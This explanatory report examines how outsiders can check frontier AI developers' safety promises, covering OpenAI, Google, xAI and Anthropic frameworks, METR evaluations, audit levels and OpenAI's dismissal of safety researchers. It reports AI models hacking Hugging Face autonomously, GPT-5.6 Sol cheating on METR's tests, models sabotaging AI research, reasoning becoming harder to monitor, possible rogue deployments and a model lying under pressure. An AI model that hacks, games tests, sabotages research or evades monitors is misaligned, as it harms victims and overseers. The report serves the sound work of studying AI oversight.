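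- The security firm Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out attacks with several stages. It solved none of the challenges.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model continue to make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- OpenAI wrote that the simulated-network results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. It warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

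OpenAI also handled uncertainty in two different ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out. For long-range autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability, although its tests could easily have missed that ability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have applied the misalignment safeguards.

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should at least have clarified the rule before the release. This is a fair point, because a company that explains an ambiguous rule on release day already knows which interpretation it needs when it chooses one. OpenAI deserves credit for raising the problem itself, since outsiders would otherwise have found it harder to learn that the company had not applied the safeguards.

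Neither the critics' reading nor OpenAI's supports marking the promise as met. On the critics' reading, it was not met, because OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of staff use would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that the framework requires. The monitoring checked the model's actions only afterwards, so it could not stop harm as it happened. On OpenAI's reading, nobody can determine whether the promise was met, because nobody had a reliable test of long-range autonomy.

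### What has happened since

No authority has publicly decided whether OpenAI violated its framework or SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the California Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

The dispute returned in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, and reported that they had worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

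The hack shows that the danger described in OpenAI's framework was real and that the company needed a test for it sooner than it had one. It does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

Experts also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. A model can reach the threshold in two ways. The first requires attacks on many well-protected systems using previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the Hugging Face hack might not qualify, because the models may not have used the most serious kinds of flaw. The second requires a novel attack on a well-protected target, carried out from start to finish by a model given only a general goal.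 The hack seems closer to this description, but the framework does not define "novel" or "hardened", its word for well-protected. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and promised a technical report instead.

In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Under its new rules, staff must stop a process if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a security alert about it is false. OpenAI estimated that the extra monitoring would need about 20% more computing power. By November, it was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These measures resemble the safeguards critics had wanted in February.

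California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. The unfair competition claim alleges in part that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing. A company spokesperson replied that the state was singling OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

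No court has ruled on the case. Press accounts of the suit mention neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex, so a ruling might not settle what the framework required in February.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning about each answer. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Some of that difference may come from the extra reasoning time rather than a better model.

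Google's Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that it had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

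A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think was already running on this model, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it.

The quoted promise is to evaluate, not to publish, and Google says it did evaluate. A reviewer should therefore mark whether Google kept the promise as undecidable. Google could settle the question by giving the dates of the additional tests and naming the model it tested. The first answer is easier for an outsider to criticise, because if the score rose as much as Google reported, the company needed to explain why the old evaluations still applied, whichever model Deep Think was using.

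### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's framework of August 2025 included an unusually clear rule. According to Gallagher, the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. The rule as Gallagher describes it has no exception for coding models, so the promise was not met. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act as agents, as coding models do. xAI could still argue that a test of honesty in conversation reveals little about a programming tool. If it believed that, it should have written the exception into the framework before the release.

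Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the model would be under xAI's 50% limit only if 49% was the share of lies. xAI kept to its rule, but with no safety margin. Even a test of 1,000 questions would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a score of 49% could not show that the true rate was below 50%.

### Promises too vague to break

Outsiders could catch xAI because its rule contained a number, but most frameworks are harder to check. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish and follow such frameworks, and twelve of them later published one. In the December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest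 at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. The table breaks this down by subject.

| Subject | Median score | Score with every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
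| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve most on governance, largely by copying one another. For example, only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audits. The best existing practices score lowest on analysing risks and setting limits, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the necessary methods are still developing. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

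These scores measure what companies promise in writing, not whether they keep those promises. A company that scores 10% might follow its framework more closely than one that scores 34%. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that a company's practice may be better than its documents.

Low scores still matter for checking compliance, because many of the promises leave the decision to the company. The researchers found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important steps, including pausing development. A reviewer can test any promise by describing what would break it. xAI would break its promise by releasing a model that lied more than half the time. But a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise by considering one briefly and then continuing development.

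OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, that its risk assessment process "may take place" throughout a model's life, so assessing a model only once would not break this promise. The Preparedness Framework has firmer requirements, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough and may do so without the Safety Advisory Group's participation.

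Companies can reasonably defend flexible wording because they are writing rules for models that do not exist yet, and a precise limit may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A precise limit can also encourage a developer to adjust a model until it scores just under it, although Grok 4.1's 49% does not show that xAI did this. But a developer can keep its discretion and still make a promise that outsiders can check, such as publishing its reasons whenever a model exceeds a stated score and the company decides not to pause. Under the current wording, companies also have a reason to keep their rules vague, since they risk public criticism if they break a clear one.

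### Anthropic's two frameworks

Developers can also change their commitments. The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened theirs without clearly explaining why. Anthropic did explain its most important change.

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. Just before the law took effect in January 2026, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirements, instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, whose commitments remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them.

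In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the policy's central promise to pause development if the company could not put the required safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could force the company to slow down while its competitors continued. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

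Critics see the change as evidence that companies keep voluntary promises only until they become expensive. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher considers Anthropic's case the most important recent one, because a company that rewrites its rules before a release breaks neither its framework nor the law.

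Karnofsky identifies a real problem with strict rules. If crossing a threshold has serious consequences for a company, the people who interpret the tests have a reason to find that the model has not crossed it. Anthropic now treats its recent models as able to help with known biological weapons, which would have been harder to admit if doing so could have stopped the company's work. But removing the pause requirement also removes the clearest outcome that an outsider could check. Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A reviewer may find that argument weak, but it is much harder to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise over a weak argument than over a failure to pause.

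A reviewer of an Anthropic model should therefore make two lists of promises, one from the legally binding document and one from the Responsible Scaling Policy in force on release day. A release could break several promises on the second list without putting Anthropic in breach of its legal framework, as long as it met every promise on the first. The date also matters for the scores, since SaferAI's 34% applies to a policy that Anthropic replaced about two months later.

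### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026. It disclosed in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September, had fallen short in alignment tests.

The two decisions may well be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved badly in tests, whereas GPT-6 Astra had become harder to check for bad behaviour. This is serious because, as OpenAI explains, its monitors depend on models revealing their intentions in their reasoning. But the company relies on several layers of protection, and could have judged that the other layers made up for a weaker monitor.

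Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models, because they do not know how far monitorability could fall before the company would hold a model back, or how far short of the requirements GPT-6.1 Astra fell. OpenAI now writes safety cases and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. Publishing the criteria for these reviews would let readers compare the decisions.

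GPT-6 Astra also triggered the strictest commitment in the Preparedness Framework. On 10 August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold. With Astra, it instead described the assessment as preliminary, tightened security and paused only the work on the model that did not meet the new requirements.

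OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical by the time it published the system card in early September. Under the framework, OpenAI may develop a model at that level only after it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In mid-August, it was still preparing the framework's next version. A reviewer should therefore look for a published Critical standard dated before the release. The new security requirements may have served as that standard, but unless OpenAI said so at the time, a reviewer can't determine whether it kept its promise.

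### Models that never come out

The public knows about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back. Developers usually publish no report on a model that fails its tests. OpenAI's promise to publish its findings covers only "major deployments", and other developers write system cards for models they release.

The public record therefore understates how often tests stop a release. Suppose a developer tests ten models, holds back three because of the results, and publishes reports only for the seven it releases. All seven reports end in approval, so a reader might not realize that the tests stopped 30% of the models. The record would look the same if another developer tested seven models and released them all regardless of the results.

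Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. Developers may also delay a model, retrain it and release it under the same name, so that a failed test appears in the report only as an improvement, or not at all. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had behaved in unwanted ways the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused staff access until it had created new evaluations and strengthened the safeguards. Outsiders know about the pause only because OpenAI chose to describe it.

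Developers have reasons not to disclose that they delayed or cancelled a release after a failed test. Announcing the failure can reveal unreleased products to competitors and attract bad publicity that a quiet delay avoids. But a developer could publish a short yearly list of these releases without naming the models, giving the type of test involved and what the developer changed afterwards.

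## Having the claims verified by outsiders

Outsiders who have tested a model or read the developer's internal records can provide better evidence than the developer's word alone. But readers need to know how much time and access those outsiders had, because "external experts tested the model" could describe an afternoon with the public chatbot or eleven weeks inside the company.

### What to ask about an outside evaluation

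In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out what readers need to know to interpret an evaluation. They drew on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, and grouped these details under six features. They scored 20 frontier model reports published between 2023 and 2025, giving 2 points for comprehensive information on a feature, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

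| Feature | What a reader should learn | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | What they evaluated and why, and what would make the findings out of date | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Which version of the model they had, with or without safeguards, and how much time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
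| Integrity | How the company chose them, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Whether anyone independent checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

Every report described its test at least in general terms, but few described the conditions under which the evaluators worked. Only seven gave any information about access and resources, and only three gave details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly for people hired to provide human comparison scores. Twelve reports covered the evaluators' expertise, but only three covered their background. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model.

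The sample includes both developers' own reports and outsiders' reports. All seven of the outsiders' reports scored zero on integrity, no better than the developers' reports. Staufer and colleagues scored only what the reports disclosed, so a zero doesn't mean the outsiders had conflicts of interest. Practice has improved since then, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now often explains its access and any redactions in its reports.

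Besides checking the six features, a reviewer should ask who had the final say on publication, because a company that can block bad findings will make its outside evaluations look better than they were. The reviewer should also ask whether the findings could have changed the release. This can be judged by comparing the dates of the findings and the release, and by looking for any commitment to act on a bad result.

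Outsiders also do three different kinds of checks. Testers find out what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. Reviewers of a risk assessment check whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. Auditors examine the company itself, including its unreleased models, its security and how it makes decisions. A good result from one kind of check is little evidence of a good result from the other two.

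### Testing a model

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Although it does not need developers' money, it relies on their cooperation to see unreleased models. Its findings often reach the public through the developer's own system card, as with the universal jailbreak it developed for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released that model anyway and did not say what result would have prevented the release.

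The institute's own reports contain more information. In 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Staufer and colleagues gave both reports full marks for describing their scope, justifying their methods and stating their limitations, but no points for integrity.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what an outside tester can and cannot establish. METR (2026) had access to the final model and a "railfree" version, could read the model's raw reasoning, and received OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

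The model cheated too often for the measurement to work. It exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden methods at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. The result therefore depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
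| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. The conclusion is plausible but only partly independent of OpenAI, because METR based it on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied as well as on the general trend in AI capabilities.

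METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

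METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misconduct, since worse behaviour would probably have come to light too. But if OpenAI detected less misconduct in a later model, that model might just have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, outsiders can only check this with deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

### Reviewing a written risk assessment

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to non-public material and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

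Anthropic's staff survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". The overall argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

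Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, although its report did not justify it. An outsider who had only tested the model might have confirmed the low risk without noticing the bad survey. The review appeared in May, about three months after the model and too late to affect the release, but METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence.

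A reviewer who sees both the private and the public versions of a report can find differences that other readers cannot. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

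The public sentence sounded more definite than the company's internal view, though it was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Examining the company

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is probably the closest published example of an audit of frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

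It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. No model report could have supported this, because the conclusion concerned models and monitoring that outsiders never see. METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a company are a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than reports on one model at its public launch.

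The companies could not veto the final report, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and each could redact that information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its judgement. It had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and had avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The lack of criticism of a particular company therefore does not show that METR found nothing to criticise.

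A lack of time can limit an investigation as much as a lack of access. After the Hugging Face hack, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focused mostly on the week from 7 to 13 July, so it could not show whether OpenAI's agents had behaved similarly in other months.

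METR had much longer to study how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

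Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that an independent group reached the estimate and roughly what evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

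Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with better terms for METR on 15 October, while that study was still under way. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can redact only narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

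Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, which does narrower biosafety reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, while evaluators in a middle tier do not. A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" assessed an Anthropic model should check which tier they were in.

### A proposal for frontier AI audits

METR negotiated each of these arrangements separately, so their terms are hard to compare. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a common system in which an auditor would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

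The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors working at higher levels would have more access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and staff.

| Level | What the auditor needs | What a reader could conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public access, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up, assuming the company's information is accurate | The best of current practice, and the proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
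| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Whether the company as a whole appears to manage its risks as claimed | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Access across the relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions taken for granted | The same with greater confidence, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
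| AAL-4 | Enough access and verification to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits AAL-1. Its new position at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, because METR can look beyond a single model and seek information from staff directly. But even at AAL-2, a dishonest company could probably mislead an auditor, so a favourable audit does not prove that a company has hidden nothing.

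Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid. The finding would lapse automatically if one of those conditions failed, for example because the company changed the model. This would supply the expiry conditions that Staufer and colleagues found missing from all 20 reports.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote such audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a research institute that will run pilot projects, not exactly an auditor. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million at launch, some of it from employees of AI companies. METR, by contrast, refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Accepting such donations is easier to defend for a research institute than for an auditor, so AVERI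 should reconsider its policy if its pilots turn into regular audits.

### Objections to outside access

Companies worry that outsiders will lose or leak sensitive information. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive facts, such as which unreleased model it is testing, to the researchers involved, who use code names (METR, 2026). These precautions reduce the risk but don't remove it. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

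The related concern about trade secrets is stronger, because a report can expose them even if nobody leaks anything. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the heavy redactions in the November study made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that full publication would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the danger METR was worried about. That is a good reason to withhold the methods from the public, but not from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site and giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, regulators.

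Secrecy can also protect the evaluator, because hiding the test prompts makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts.

Outside audits also need funding. METR doesn't charge companies and relies on donations. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Donors might sustain one or two such groups, but probably not regular audits of every frontier developer. If developers pay instead, auditors have a reason to keep them happy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay, and for rules that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want government purchasers to require audits, which would create demand but would not by itself make auditors independent.

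Even with funding, there may be too few qualified evaluators. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Krell noted that those teams are bigger and have decades of practice. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to other organisations, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). More evaluators will help only if they are good, which is why Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme. Until the teams grow, a reviewer should look for a list of what the evaluators did not have time to examine.

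Auditors who take no money can still depend on the companies for access. METR's admissions about its Frontier Risk Report show how this dependence can soften a report without anyone demanding it. METR also discloses that it uses large amounts of free computing from the developers it assesses. The right to publish without approval removes one source of pressure, but a company that dislikes the results can still decline to renew the arrangement. A legal right of access would address this better. MINT Research says such access is becoming a legal obligation and cites Illinois's SB 315, which AVERI endorsed and the governor has signed.

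Finally, audits need clear criteria. If a developer's promises are vague, an auditor can confirm that the developer kept them without learning whether anyone is safer. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors set their own criteria as well as check the company's. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Auditors need not wait for better standards, though, because they can find some errors without them. METR, for example, noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

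### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators get much of their information from a company's staff, so a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI matters to anyone who relies on the evaluators' reports.

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

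OpenAI said the three employees it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of them had broken the policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI has not published the details.

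According to the Journal's later account, carried in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Its investigators found that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

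All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak was told, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He said he had shared a proposal with Greenblatt only after OpenAI authorised the contact and he had removed company secrets. Wang was told the reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove that access almost a year earlier and had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said the access itself was not the problem.

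Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denied leaking confidential information to the press, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot properly publish, but its silence leaves the researchers with no specific charge to answer.

The public facts show that OpenAI and the person it had chosen to deal with METR, its evaluator, disagreed about what he was allowed to do. They do not show that OpenAI dismissed anyone for giving METR accurate information it was entitled to have, or that METR's report on the hack was wrong or incomplete because of pressure on staff. Employees who see such a disagreement may keep quiet even about things they are free to discuss. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published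 independent evidence of how widespread this fear is.

OpenAI and METR appear to have continued cooperating. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. This shows that OpenAI still allowed critical findings to be published, but it does not show how freely OpenAI's staff now speak to evaluators.

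The three researchers OpenAI fired wrote to the company asking for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi considers those rules an important early test of the company's promise to support open discussion. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. For any outside evaluation, a reviewer should check whether the company has a rule like this, whether employees could speak to the evaluators without a manager present, and what protects them if the company later objects.

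## Working out what the gaps mean for accountability

A gap in a model report matters when somebody needed the missing information to act. More disclosure does not by itself make a developer accountable. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's idea of accountability as a relationship in which an "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum". The forum must be able to question the explanation and impose consequences if it is inadequate.

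A developer that publishes a 300-page card has given an explanation, but it is accountable for the release only if someone can make it answer questions about the card and impose consequences for a bad answer. An outside reviewer can get answers only if the developer cooperates, and can do little about a bad one beyond embarrassing the developer.

### Who is left unable to act

| Gap | Who is affected | What they cannot do |
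|---|---|---|
| No report at release | Adopter | Compare the model's risks with a rival's before signing a contract |
| No threshold | Regulator | Show that a test result should have led the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back |
| No named decision-maker | Court | Establish who knew about a warning and overruled it |
| No outside check | Adopter or regulator | Test the developer's account against anyone else's |
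| An omitted harm | Worker or affected person | Show that the developer knew about the danger, or should have |

Some of these people can get the information in other ways. A regulator may have the power to demand documents, and a large customer can ask questions before it buys. A court can order a company to hand over its files, but only after somebody has sued.

People harmed by someone else's use of a model usually have no contract with the developer and no right to its files. Suppose a stalker used the invented developer's model to find a victim. The report does not cover stalking, so the victim could not tell whether the developer had ignored a known danger or never thought of it, which could matter in a negligence claim. Data labellers have a similar problem. Few release reports describe labellers' working conditions, so they have little to compare their own with.

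A reviewer should therefore give extra weight to gaps that affect people with no other source of information.

### What public-sector buyers could not learn

Adopters ought to be in a stronger position, because vendors want to sell to them. Kuehnert and colleagues examined how much this helps American state and local governments. Many of them ask vendors to complete an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as training data, performance and intended use. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, created the form and keeps a public registry of completed copies.

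The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers separately scored the answers on four subjects, from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), and then settled their disagreements.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. None of the vendors that reported results used a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products.

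One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. If a city used such a product to answer 10,000 questions a month, 90% accuracy would mean 1,000 wrong answers. But if the vendor had tested it on easy questions and it got only 70% of the city's questions right, there would be 3,000. The city could not tell from the FactSheet which figure to plan for.

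Another vendor answered the question about performance by saying that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%. That helps the buyer budget, but the buyer still doesn't know whether the reports are correct.

The interviews help explain these answers. Vendors saw the public registry partly as a place to advertise. They also feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain whatever they told a government, and one described its methods as "our edge". Others could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. So when a frontier developer leaves information out of its report, a city can end up without that information too, even if it has never dealt with the developer.

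Buyers did not always look for technical evidence either. One official wanted to discuss only how a product would solve the problem, not how it worked. The coalition's reviews mainly check whether a form is complete, not accurate.

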